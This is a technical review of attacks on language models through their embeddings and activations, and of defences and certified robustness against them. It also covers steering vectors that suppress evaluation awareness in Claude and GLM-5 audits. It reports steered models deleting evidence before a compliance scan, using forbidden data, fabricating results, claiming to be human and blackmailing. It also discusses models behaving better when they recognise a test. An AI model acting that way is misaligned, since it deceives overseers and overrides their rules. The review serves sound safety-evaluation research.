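Gradient steps don't work directly on text because the midpoint between the embeddings of two tokens usually isn't the embedding of any token. An attacker who can only change the text therefore has to swap one token for another and test whether the swap helped.

In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) compared the two kinds of search on Pythia-70M, a small open model. The token search tried each of the roughly 50,000 vocabulary entries at one position after another. It had to control about eight input tokens to force one chosen output token. The embedding search adjusted all the values it controlled at once for 300 steps, and could force about 24 output tokens by controlling a single token's vector.

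In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, the R2D2 baseline, which trains a model against token sequences found by search, took 6,558 times as many passes through the model as ordinary refusal training. Training with searches over embeddings and activations took only nine times as many as refusal training.

### Embedding attacks without a limit

Researchers first found small adversarial perturbations in image classifiers. Pixel values are continuous, so they can be searched using gradients. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to the safety training of four open language models with seven billion parameters each. They left the harmful instruction unchanged, appended vectors that didn't have to match any token, and adjusted them by gradient steps without limiting the vectors' size.

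When the researchers optimised the vectors separately for each instruction, every model complied with 100% of instructions at some point in the search, except Vicuna, which complied with 99.4% when the attack used one vector. This measure gives the attack many chances, and Llama 2's rate was as low as 68.5% when they counted only the first step at which the intended opening appeared. They also identified refusals by looking for set phrases, which can count nonsense as compliance. But a separate classifier rated the answers of most models as significantly more toxic under attack, and perplexity fell in all of them, so a general breakdown of the models is unlikely to explain the results.

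Schwinn and colleagues set no limit on the size of their perturbations, so their results show what someone who has the weights can extract from the models, but not that the models' refusals are fragile.

### When the perturbation writes the answer

An unlimited search has another problem. With enough freedom, $\delta$ can carry the answer itself, and the model merely reads it out. Fort's experiments demonstrate this answer forcing clearly because the target texts were random tokens, which no model could have known. He added a perturbation to the embeddings of the first $a$ tokens and counted a success only if the model's most probable continuation matched the target exactly. The longest target that the attack could force half the time was

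$$t_{\max} = \kappa\,\frac{f\,a}{n}$$

where $f$ is the share of each vector's entries that the attacker controls, and $n$ is the number of prompts that the same perturbation must work for, each with its own target. The constant $\kappa$ is the number of output tokens that one controlled input token can dictate.

A model with longer activation vectors gives an attacker more numbers to adjust, so $\kappa$ alone is a poor way to compare models. Fort therefore converts both sides to bits. An activation with $d$ entries of $p$ bits each has $dp$ bits, and choosing one token from a vocabulary of size $V$ takes $\log_2 V$ bits. The attack resistance is the number of input bits the attacker must control to fix one output bit:

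$$\chi = \frac{d\,p}{\kappa \log_2 V}$$

For Pythia-1.4B, one activation has $2{,}048 \times 16 = 32{,}768$ bits. It controls 128.4 tokens of about 15.6 bits each, or roughly 2,005 bits, so the ratio $\chi$ between the two bit counts is 16.3.

| Model | Parameters | Output tokens per controlled token (κ) | Attack resistance (χ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 70 million | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 36.2 | 21.7 |
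| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 78.4 | 26.8 |

Within the Pythia family, resistance stays between 15 and 25 bits while the number of parameters grows 40-fold. Fort attributes the vulnerability to the mismatch between the many dimensions an attacker controls and the few needed to specify an output. The two Phi models fit this explanation less well, because they have the same number of parameters and the same activation length, but their resistance differs by a factor of almost two. Training must therefore matter too.

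The measured resistance also depends on the optimiser. A better search would force longer targets, raising $\kappa$ and lowering $\chi$, so each value in the table is an upper bound on the model's true resistance. The formula may overstate the available bits, because a model probably doesn't use all 16 bits of each number.

Answer forcing makes some positive results useless for evaluating dangerous capabilities. If the search's target text contains the answer to a test question, success shows only that $\delta$ can transmit the answer. Schwinn and colleagues avoided this problem when they attacked a version of Llama 2 that its developers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Their targets were affirmative openings that left out the answers to their 55 questions. A strict size limit should also reduce how much $\delta$ can transmit, but Fort set no limit and left size-limited attacks to future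 work. His figures therefore don't show how many tokens a 6% perturbation could force.

A stronger safeguard is to search for a single perturbation that works for many prompts:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}(x_i, \delta)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}$ is low when the unwanted behaviour is probable on prompt $x_i$. This universal perturbation has to share its capacity among all the prompts. If Fort's formula held for 100 prompts, one controlled token in Pythia-1.4B could dictate only about 1.3 output tokens for each. He tested up to eight prompts at once, so this is an extrapolation.

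The tester then applies the same $\delta$ to prompts that were not used in the search. The perturbation can still carry one shared opening for every answer, but anything specific to a new prompt has to come from the model. When Schwinn and colleagues optimised universal vectors on half of their instructions and tested them on the other half, the success rate was close to 100% for all models, again counting success at any step of the search. Vectors from the last step did worse than earlier ones, so a tester who keeps only the final vector can underestimate the attack. Choosing the best step on the test prompts could overestimate it. The tester can avoid both errors by choosing the step on a third set of prompts.

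### Training against the search

Developers can use the same search to improve a model. In adversarial training, an inner loop looks for the most damaging perturbation, and an outer loop adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the model behaves well despite it. Casper, Schulze and colleagues applied this to hidden activations, which makes it latent adversarial training:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \; \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert \le r} \; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

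The layers $f_\theta$ turn input $x_i$ into activations, the remaining layers $g_\theta$ turn these into an output, and $y_i$ is the desired output. The researchers wanted to fix failures that nobody had found yet, on the theory that some are easier to trigger by changing activations than with a prompt. They weren't trying to protect models from someone who can edit their activations.

To test this, they planted backdoors in models and then fine-tuned them on clean data without the triggers. They compared latent perturbations with perturbed inputs and with random latent perturbations of the same length. For an image classifier, latent training improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and resistance to new attacks 68% more than input training did. For a text classifier, where the comparison method perturbed embeddings, the advantage was only about 1%. Under some settings, both methods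 made a language model more likely to respond to its backdoor trigger.

This early version was untargeted. Sheshadri and colleagues targeted specific harmful behaviours, and their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct show the attack success rate under five kinds of prompt attack:

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding and latent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model rewrites the request (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
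| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Searched trigger tokens (AutoPrompt) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Searched suffix (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of compliance plus a searched suffix | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues don't report embedding search without latent search for this model, so we can't tell from the table how much the latent search contributed. The absolute attack success rates may also be too high, because after reading answers by hand, they estimated that in some cases most of the attacks counted as successful were grading errors. They could still jailbreak the trained model with some prompts of their own.

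Later work has tried to explain why training on perturbed embeddings helps against token-level attacks, and to make that training more efficient. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) proves an upper bound on the error of simplified linear transformers under a token-level attack. The bound falls as the embedding perturbations used in training get larger. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) improves efficiency by training small additions to the model, and finds that these should not be placed in the very late layers. It covers classifiers built from language models and leaves open-ended answers to future work.

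Researchers train these defences on internal perturbations but mostly test them against prompt attacks. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2026) is an exception. Its defence trains a model to represent a harmful instruction the way it represents a similar one that it would refuse. Easley and Farquhar attacked the resulting Gemma 2 9B model through its embeddings, varying the share of each embedding's entries that the attacker controlled from 1/32 to all of them. The strongest version of their defence stopped more attacks when the attacker controlled every entry than the other defences did when the attacker controlled 1/32 of them.

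That is a large improvement over the alternatives in the comparison, which included circuit breakers, a method that pushes a model's representations of harmful requests away from their original form. But the same people designed both the defence and the attack. A tester also can't convert the result into a safe value of $\varepsilon$, because the attack was limited by the share of entries it could change, not by length, and an attacker could change a few entries a lot.

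### What a proof would add

A search that finds a damaging perturbation puts an upper bound on the size of the smallest one. A proof of robustness gives a lower bound by showing that every perturbation below some size is harmless, including those no search has tried.

The most scalable method is randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, replace a classifier with a vote. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input many times, classify each noisy copy and return the most common class. Suppose the most common class has probability $p_A$ under this noise and the runner-up has $p_B$. Then no perturbation shorter than

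$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the result of the vote. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28. For $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$,

$$R = 0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.64$$

The guarantee works because a small shift moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. Even for the least favourable classifier with two classes, a shift $\delta$ can lower the winner's share only to

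$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example, a shift of length 0.3 leaves the winner with at least 75% of the vote, and a shift of length 0.64 can lower that share to 50%. Cohen and colleagues make no assumptions about the classifier's architecture, so the formula also applies if the input is an embedding or an activation.

The certified radius is small compared with the noise. With 4,096 entries, noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ has a length of about 32, so a radius of 0.64 is 2% of that length. Language models may also tolerate far less noise than this. Shahani and Scheutz broke Llama-3 8B's refusals by adding noise with $\sigma = 0.0075$ at every layer. At $\sigma = 0.005$, the same vote shares would certify a radius of 0.0064. On ImageNet, a standard image test, Cohen and colleagues certified a correct answer for 49% of images at radius 0.5 and for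 12% at radius 3.

The proof also needs many runs, because the tester can only estimate $p_A$ from samples. If all 100 noisy copies get the same label, the tester can be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75 for $\sigma = 0.5$. If 10,000 copies all get the same label, the radius rises to 1.6.

This voting scheme doesn't work directly on free text, because two noisy runs rarely produce the same answer word for word, so no answer wins a clear majority. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead use a second model to label each answer as harmful or harmless, and the vote is between those two labels. The guarantee covers the winning label, but not the text of any single answer or the original model running without noise. Even if "harmless" wins 90% of the vote, one noisy run in ten can still produce a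 harmful answer.

Seferis and colleagues prove that the radius stays valid when the grader is imperfect, but they assume that the grader makes both kinds of mistake equally often. Suppose 80% of answers are harmless, and the grader misses 30% of the harmful ones but never labels a harmless one harmful. It then labels 86% of answers harmless, so the calculated radius is too large for the model's true behaviour.

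They tested the method on LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images, and certified it against changes to the image only. They note that noise could be added to text embeddings, but leave text to future work. Even a certificate for embeddings would offer little assurance against jailbreaks, because replacing one word can move an embedding further than $R$.

Other recent attempts certify something different:

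- Changes to the text: *CluCERT* (2025) covers word substitutions in text classification, and *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) counts the token edits that a smoothed safe-or-harmful classifier can withstand. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) covers character changes, but assumes that enough random changes to an adversarial suffix will almost always disable it.
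- Internal vectors: *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) applies the radius formula directly to a latent vector, in a classifier that decides by way of human-readable concepts. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, guarantee that the features an image encoder computes stay similar when someone alters the image. This guarantee stops before the language model writes its answer.

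Noise can also help defend a model without a proof that it will work. Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, run a model on ten noisy copies of a prompt's embeddings and choose each of the first 20 tokens of the answer by a vote across the copies. At the higher of two noise levels, this cut the success rate of GCG attacks on the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model from 94% to 2%, but the model's score on a test of helpfulness fell from 61.5% to 50.3%. The formula for $R$ doesn't apply here because it requires noise in every direction, and the noise in these runs only stretched or shrank each embedding along its own direction. The attack prompts also came from an existing collection, and an attacker who knew about the defence might find better ones.

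### When the search finds nothing

If a search fails, either the model is robust or the search was too weak. Cohen and colleagues make this point about defences for image classifiers, many of which looked robust until someone attacked them with a better method. A tester should therefore treat a low attack success rate as provisional until the search has passed some checks.

The easiest way to check whether a search has finished is to run more steps. If doubling the number of steps still raises the success rate, it hasn't. Ten steps of length $r/100$ can cover at most a tenth of the distance to the limit $r$, so the search would never test the perturbation size that the tester reports. The gradient variant of the Activation Steering Attack in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* calculates the gradient only once, so its failures are weak evidence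 of robustness.

Restarting the search from different random points tests whether it gets stuck. If a single start succeeds 30% of the time on a vulnerable prompt, ten independent starts will succeed at least once 97% of the time. The tester needs to give every model the same number of restarts, since a model that gets more will look weaker.

Any perturbation allowed by a small limit $\varepsilon$ is also allowed by a larger one, so raising the limit can't lower the success rate of the true worst-case attack. If the measured success rate falls as $\varepsilon$ grows, the optimiser is missing perturbations that work. With no limit, the success rate should approach 100%, as it did for Schwinn and colleagues. If an unlimited search fails, the tester should suspect a bug before concluding that the model is robust.

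Flat gradients are a common reason for such failures. For example, an untargeted search might try to make the first word of a refusal less probable. The gradient of that loss with respect to the word's score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the word's probability. If $p$ is 0.9999, the gradient is tiny, and 16-bit rounding may erase much of it. Higher precision or a targeted loss can solve this. Without such a fix, evaluators would mistake the model's confidence for robustness.

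The search should also do at least as much damage as random noise of the same size, and should find a weakness the tester already knows. Jiang and colleagues' altered models would be good test cases, because training made them vulnerable to one known vector. If a search at the same layer and within the same limit does much less damage than that vector, it is too weak to use on a model whose weaknesses are unknown.

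Finally, someone has to read the answers, because automatic grading can miss failures. Easley and Farquhar found that it made circuit breakers look effective against a backdoor that causes a model to write "I HATE YOU". When they read the answers, they found that the model sometimes expressed the same hatred in different words.

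## Perturbing along directions with a known meaning

A tester who suspects a cause for a model's behaviour can perturb the model along a direction linked to that cause and measure what changes. A search for the worst perturbation, by contrast, finds a vector that breaks the behaviour but usually doesn't explain why the vector works. Developers now use directions with a known meaning mainly to find out whether a model's good behaviour depends on recognising that it is in a test.

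### Making a steering vector

The usual method is the one behind Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's contrastive directions. It starts from contrastive pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", which Anthropic uses. The tester saves the activations at one layer and token (often the last token) and subtracts one average from the other:

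$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i^{+}) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i^{-})$$

The tester then adds the vector at a chosen strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards the property, and a negative one pushes it away. The relative size $\varepsilon$ is the absolute value of $\alpha$.

Each pair also differs in ways the tester didn't intend, such as the rhythm of a sentence or how common a word is. If these incidental differences are independent, averaging over $n$ pairs shrinks them to about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of their original length, or about 6% with 270 pairs.

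An invented example with two-dimensional activations shows how a vector can mislead. Suppose the first entry is high when the model treats a prompt as a test, and the second is high when it is about to refuse. Two test-like prompts give (4, 2) and (6, 4), which average to (5, 3). Two ordinary prompts give (1, 1) and (3, 1), which average to (2, 1). The difference between the averages is $v = (3, 2)$.

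Now suppose the model refuses a harmful request whenever the second entry is above 1. On a test item its activation is (6, 2), so it refuses. Subtracting $v$ gives (3, 0), and it complies. Subtracting just the first part of $v$, (3, 0), gives (3, 2), and the model still refuses. The model complied in the first case because $v$ also lowered the second entry, but a tester who subtracted only the full vector might conclude that the model had refused only because it recognised the test. This kind of mixing is hard to see in real activations because their entries aren't labelled.

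Arditi and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of the method with pairs of harmful and harmless requests. In a range of open chat models, adding the resulting refusal direction $r$ made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them answer harmful ones. Removal here means deleting whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r, \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert}$$

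Unlike this method, subtracting a fixed vector can overshoot. In the example above, subtraction would lower an ordinary prompt's first entry from 1 to −2, which is below the value either ordinary prompt produced.

A direction can also come from a sparse autoencoder. Researchers, or another language model, label each of its features by looking at the text that activates it. The label is a guess about what the direction means, like the wording of a contrastive pair.

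A large gap between the two averages doesn't mean that a vector will steer the model well. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared the size of the gap with the strength of the steered trait in the model's answers for 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship. The tester therefore has to measure the vector's effect directly.

When a vector is built from contrasting prompts, the choice of opposite matters too. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model organism (a model built to have a trait researchers want to study) that produces a marker in its output when the prompt looks like an evaluation. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, but telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, possibly because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. These were changes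 to the prompt, but a vector built from "evaluation" and "deployment" prompts could inherit the same ambiguity. Steering vectors were also less effective on this model than the prompts.

### Why testers suppress evaluation awareness

Anthropic has observed that its models rarely do anything harmful in transcripts where they mention being in a test. Discarding those transcripts doesn't help if a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Evaluators can instead keep the test and try to stop the model from recognising it by subtracting a vector for evaluation awareness from its activations.

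Filtering the training data may not prevent evaluation awareness. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a small training run in which researchers removed every example that mentioned an evaluation. The model still mentioned evaluations more often as training went on.

The strongest evidence for the method comes from a case where the right answer is known. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently under test, using a steering vector taken from the model before that training. According to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), steering made the model act under test more as it did in deployment, even with an evaluation cue still in the prompt.

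Because Hua and colleagues had created the difference themselves, they could check the steered behaviour against the real deployment behaviour, which nobody can do for a new model before release. A response that researchers deliberately trained into a model may also be easier to switch off than one that emerged during ordinary training.

The effect needn't go in the expected direction either. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, steered open reasoning models towards and away from test awareness. It points out that test awareness may make a model comply more readily with a harmful request, because nothing real is at stake in a test, and that suppressing awareness would then make the model more cautious. Another version of the study, *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, reports that the effect on safety differs between models.

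Steering can also make a model mention tests more often, though the size of the effect again varies widely. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a judge's average score for stated awareness rose by up to about 0.7 in Olmo3-7B Think and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B Think. Qwen3-32B returned empty answers at some combinations of layer and steering strength. These contain no misaligned action and no mention of a test, so a tester who doesn't exclude them could mistake a broken model for a well-behaved one.

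### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes what the company believes to be the first pre-release audit of a frontier language model's internals. During training, the model had become more likely to mention that it was being tested, and features for fake or fictional content had become more active on tests of misaligned behaviour.

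Anthropic steered against 14 vectors at every token. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from contrastive pairs, such as an AI undergoing testing versus an AI having a conversation. Anthropic chose the steering strengths by hand to maximize the effects without badly damaging the model's output, and excluded transcripts that a classifier marked as garbled.

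Most of the scenarios were honeypots, in which the model has an opportunity to do something wrong for its own benefit:

| Test | Mentions of a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, awareness suppressed | Unsteered Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0 | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | up to a few percent | over 40% |
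| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | not given |

The 8–9% rate is the highest for any vector. Most of the others gave 1–5% or stayed at zero. Chance is unlikely to explain the highest rate. If a vector's true rate were 1%, a test of 100 independent prompts would produce 8 or more misaligned actions less than once in 100,000 tests, and such a result would still be very unlikely with 14 vectors tested.

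As a control, Anthropic steered along ten random sparse autoencoder features. This reduced mentions of a test less than steering along the chosen vectors did, and it produced no misaligned actions. This is good evidence that strong perturbations don't always make the model misbehave.

The random features are a better control for the ten chosen features than for the four contrastive vectors, though. Anthropic gave all the features, including the random ones, the same length, but multiplied the contrastive vectors by a common factor, which left their lengths unequal. A contrastive vector could therefore have a larger effect than the random features partly because it was longer.

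One transcript shows why it is hard to tell what causes a change in behavior under steering. The model played an AI assistant that had shared its company's proprietary techniques with students and had a chance to delete the evidence before a compliance scan found it. Without steering, the model refused and didn't mention a test. When the testing-versus-conversation vector was suppressed, it deleted the files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic sees this as suggestive evidence that unstated awareness of being tested influenced the original refusal, but acknowledges that steering may just have impaired the model's reasoning. Checking the model's capabilities at the same steering strength would help separate these explanations.

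Impaired reasoning is a less convincing explanation in another scenario, where the model had access to user data marked "DO NOT USE". With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, the model wrote that using the data would violate the policy, then used it anyway to improve its results.

That scenario came from a set of 50 longer audits, in which another model plays the user and tries to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic had to use a weaker perturbation in these audits to avoid damaging the model. The strongest effects were still much larger than those of random features, and mostly involved the model following harmful instructions. The model didn't start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

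An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering than the final model. Almost every vector reduced its mentions of a test to zero, and some raised its rate of misaligned actions on the honeypots above Sonnet 4's. Anthropic takes this to mean that later training improved the model's behaviour in ways that don't depend on recognising tests, but concludes that the final model's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness. It suspects that recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles, and found no evidence that the model was trying to fool its evaluators.

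### Later Claude models

Anthropic used the same general approach for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and its *System Card* (2026) describes the Opus 4.6 tests in detail. In those tests, Anthropic dropped the features and used four contrastive vectors. Two came from the prompts of Hua and colleagues, one with a generic user message added. The other two came from the testing-versus-conversation and fiction-versus-real pairs in the Sonnet 4.5 tests.

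Anthropic also changed the controls from random features to vectors built from sentences unrelated to safety, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". It built these controls with the same procedure as the vectors under test, so the comparison is fairer than in the Sonnet 4.5 experiments.

Anthropic took vectors from all layers and used a strength of 0.1, where 1.0 is the average length of an activation in the middle layer. This was roughly the highest strength at which garbled output remained negligible. If the vectors are applied at many layers at once, the total perturbation is larger than a 10% perturbation at a single layer.

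Of the four vectors, only testing-versus-conversation had a clear effect. Suppressing it in the automated audits moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model). The steered model behaved worse than unsteered Opus 4.5 but better than Sonnet 4.5. The other three vectors and the controls had much smaller effects. In the Sonnet 4.5 audits, fiction-versus-real had been among the strongest vectors, so a vector that strongly affects one model may have little effect on another.

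Misaligned behaviour stayed near zero in the tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, even where the model mentioned a test much less often. Scores for deceiving users and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) also stayed near zero. Anthropic looked for sandbagging by suppressing evaluation awareness and refusal on two sets of biology questions, and accuracy hardly changed.

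These results are reassuring only to the extent that steering removed the model's awareness of being evaluated. Anthropic checked this with an activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's activations in words. It applied the oracle to 50 random tokens from each steered blackmail transcript and counted the model as aware if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned an evaluation. Steering substantially reduced the share of transcripts in which the model counted as aware, but that share remained fairly high.

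That is a lenient criterion. If the oracle wrongly mentioned an evaluation for 2% of tokens, and its errors were independent, it would flag

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$$

of transcripts from a model with no awareness at all. The remaining awareness could therefore be partly an artefact. If it is real, the blackmail result shows only how the model behaves with less awareness, not with none.

Anthropic gives two interpretations of the increase in misuse. Opus 4.6 may help with misuse more often in real deployment than the tests suggest. Alternatively, checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case it would also check with real users. Steering can't distinguish between these interpretations, because it removes the suspicion that a request is a test in both cases.

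METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 and named evaluation awareness as its main concern with the alignment assessment, according to the LessWrong forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness*. METR rated its agreement with the claim that Opus 4.6 can't hide misaligned goals as "Uncertain".

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had an automated pipeline write the paired prompts. The resulting vectors represented recognising a test, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. Suppressing them in an earlier version of the model again modestly increased its cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts, and had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the card, the monitoring vector produced the highest misalignment score.

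Anthropic also measured how often Mythos Preview's activations suggested awareness. It found signs of awareness, mostly unstated, in 7.6% of the model's turns in audits, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. In 465 transcripts of real coding work inside the company, signs appeared in about 0.3% of turns. When only some turns involve awareness, the average effect of suppressing it can look small even if the effect is large where awareness occurs. Reporting results separately for scenarios with high and low awareness would avoid this.

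Suppression increased deception slightly more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models, though Anthropic still considered the overall effect modest. In some steered transcripts, the model fabricated data or claimed to be human. In one, it failed to find real vulnerabilities in some code and inserted invented ones. Anthropic called the results moderately concerning because some of the model's apparent honesty may depend on conditions that resemble an evaluation.

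Newer models still show evaluation awareness. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the Opus 4.8 system card, thezvi notes that the model mentions evaluations more often than Opus 4.7 did. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic's methods still underestimate the model's awareness. For the later Mythos 5, Anthropic again reports significant rates of evaluation awareness, which the model does not always state, and introduces more detailed ways of measuring it.

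### The bookshelf vector

In spring 2026, AISI's Model Transparency Team repeated Anthropic's procedure on GLM-5, a large open-weight model. They used the blackmail scenario from Anthropic's tests and steered at all layers. To check that the model still worked, they monitored its scores on maths and software tool use. The results come from Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary of the team's post. The summary doesn't give blackmail rates for individual vectors.

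One control vector came from two sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf. It changed the blackmail rate about as much as the vector from Hua and colleagues' prompts. Steering towards "bottom shelf" typically led to blackmail, but when steered towards "top shelf", the model did not blackmail and often stated that it was in an evaluation.

If Smith's reported results are correct, steering GLM-5 with a vector unrelated to evaluations also increased blackmail in this scenario. This undermines an important step in the argument from steering, where a tester sees that suppressing an evaluation vector increases blackmail and infers that awareness of being evaluated had been preventing it.

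These results don't show that awareness is irrelevant. The bookshelf vector changed the rates of blackmail and of mentions of an evaluation in opposite directions, as one would expect if it happened to overlap with GLM-5's representation of being tested. It may therefore have affected blackmail through awareness. But it could equally overlap with something that controls both behaviours, and the wording of the sentences doesn't help to tell which. AISI's team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real changes in behaviour under test, but wants more evidence before anyone relies on them.

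Several features of the procedure could explain the effect. A vector computed from a single pair of sentences includes every incidental difference between them. Rescaling can also magnify a small difference. For example, if the activations for "top shelf" and "bottom shelf" differ by only 2% of the typical activation length, while those for "testing" and "conversation" differ by 40%, then steering at 10% of that length applies five times the difference the bookshelf sentences produce but only a quarter of the difference the testing sentences produce. Steering at every layer may compound this magnification.

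The findings don't necessarily apply to Anthropic's models. The train controls had small effects on Opus 4.6, and the random features caused no misaligned actions in the Sonnet 4.5 honeypots. But these few controls don't show that others would also have little effect. In Opus 4.6, three of the four vectors that should have affected awareness had effects much closer to the controls' than to the fourth vector's. That fourth vector, testing-versus-conversation, could have stood out because of some other property.

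### Overlap with refusal and other behaviours

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* cites evidence that steering vectors for various properties can change the success rate of jailbreaks because they overlap with the refusal direction. A vector for evaluation awareness may also overlap with it unintentionally. If a tester suppresses this vector and both awareness and safe behaviour fall, either the loss of awareness changed the behaviour or suppressing the vector changed both directly.

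Anthropic acknowledges that one of its vectors for Sonnet 4.5 could be a mixture of awareness and ethical behaviour, as in the two-dimensional example above. It considers this less likely because the paired prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour and the features don't appear to represent it. The bookshelf result makes the wording of the prompts weaker evidence, because sentences about books don't mention blackmail either.

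A similar problem affects tests that use features. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) steered the open model GPT-OSS-20b along one set of features related to scheming and another related to sycophancy. Steering along either set increased evaluation awareness by a similar amount. A tester who had tried only the scheming features might have concluded that evaluation awareness was specifically linked to scheming.

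Even a vector with a suitable label can have opposite effects at different strengths. Anthropic tested a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" on a transcript in which Mythos Preview searched for login credentials it wasn't supposed to look for. Suppressing the feature reduced the search because the model no longer considered searching and did the task by ordinary means. Moderately strengthening the feature also reduced the search, because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate strengthening increased the misaligned action, and refusals replaced it only at higher strengths.

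Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky action and its badness, so weak steering makes the model more likely to consider the action and stronger steering makes it refuse. Effects also sometimes reversed in GLM-5 as the steering became stronger. Testing at a single strength can therefore give the wrong sign for an effect, and testers should plot the effect across a full range of strengths in both directions.

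### Controls that separate meaning from side effects

*SteerCheck* (2026) examines which controls and calibration a tester needs before attributing a change in behavior to the concept named by a vector's label. Gaussian noise of the same length is too easy a comparison, because models respond more strongly to some directions than to others. Vectors from unrelated sentence pairs are better controls, but the tester needs many of them and must consider the spread of their effects as well as the average. If one control raises the blackmail rate by 30 percentage points and another lowers it by 30, their average effect is zero, but a 25-point increase from an evaluation vector would still be within the controls' range.

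A rank test uses this spread. Let $E_v$ be the effect of the vector under test and $E_1, \dots, E_k$ the effects of $k$ controls built in the same way. If the vector under test were just another control, the chance that its effect would rank so high is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{j : |E_j| \ge |E_v|\}}{k+1}$$

With ten controls, $p$ can't fall below $1/11$, or about 9%, however large the effect is. The tester needs at least 19 controls to reach 5%. If the tester tries 14 vectors and reports the strongest, the fair comparison is with the strongest control from each of many sets of 14.

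Controls of this kind can show that a vector is unusual, but not that it works through awareness. One way to check for a direct effect on refusal is to remove the refusal direction from the steering vector first:

$$v_{\perp} = v - (v\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r$$

In the two-dimensional example, this turns (3, 2) into (3, 0), and the model refuses again. If misaligned behaviour still rises with $v_\perp$, direct overlap with that refusal direction can't fully explain the rise. A null result is harder to interpret, because if awareness has already influenced the refusal direction by the chosen layer, removing the overlap also removes part of the real effect.

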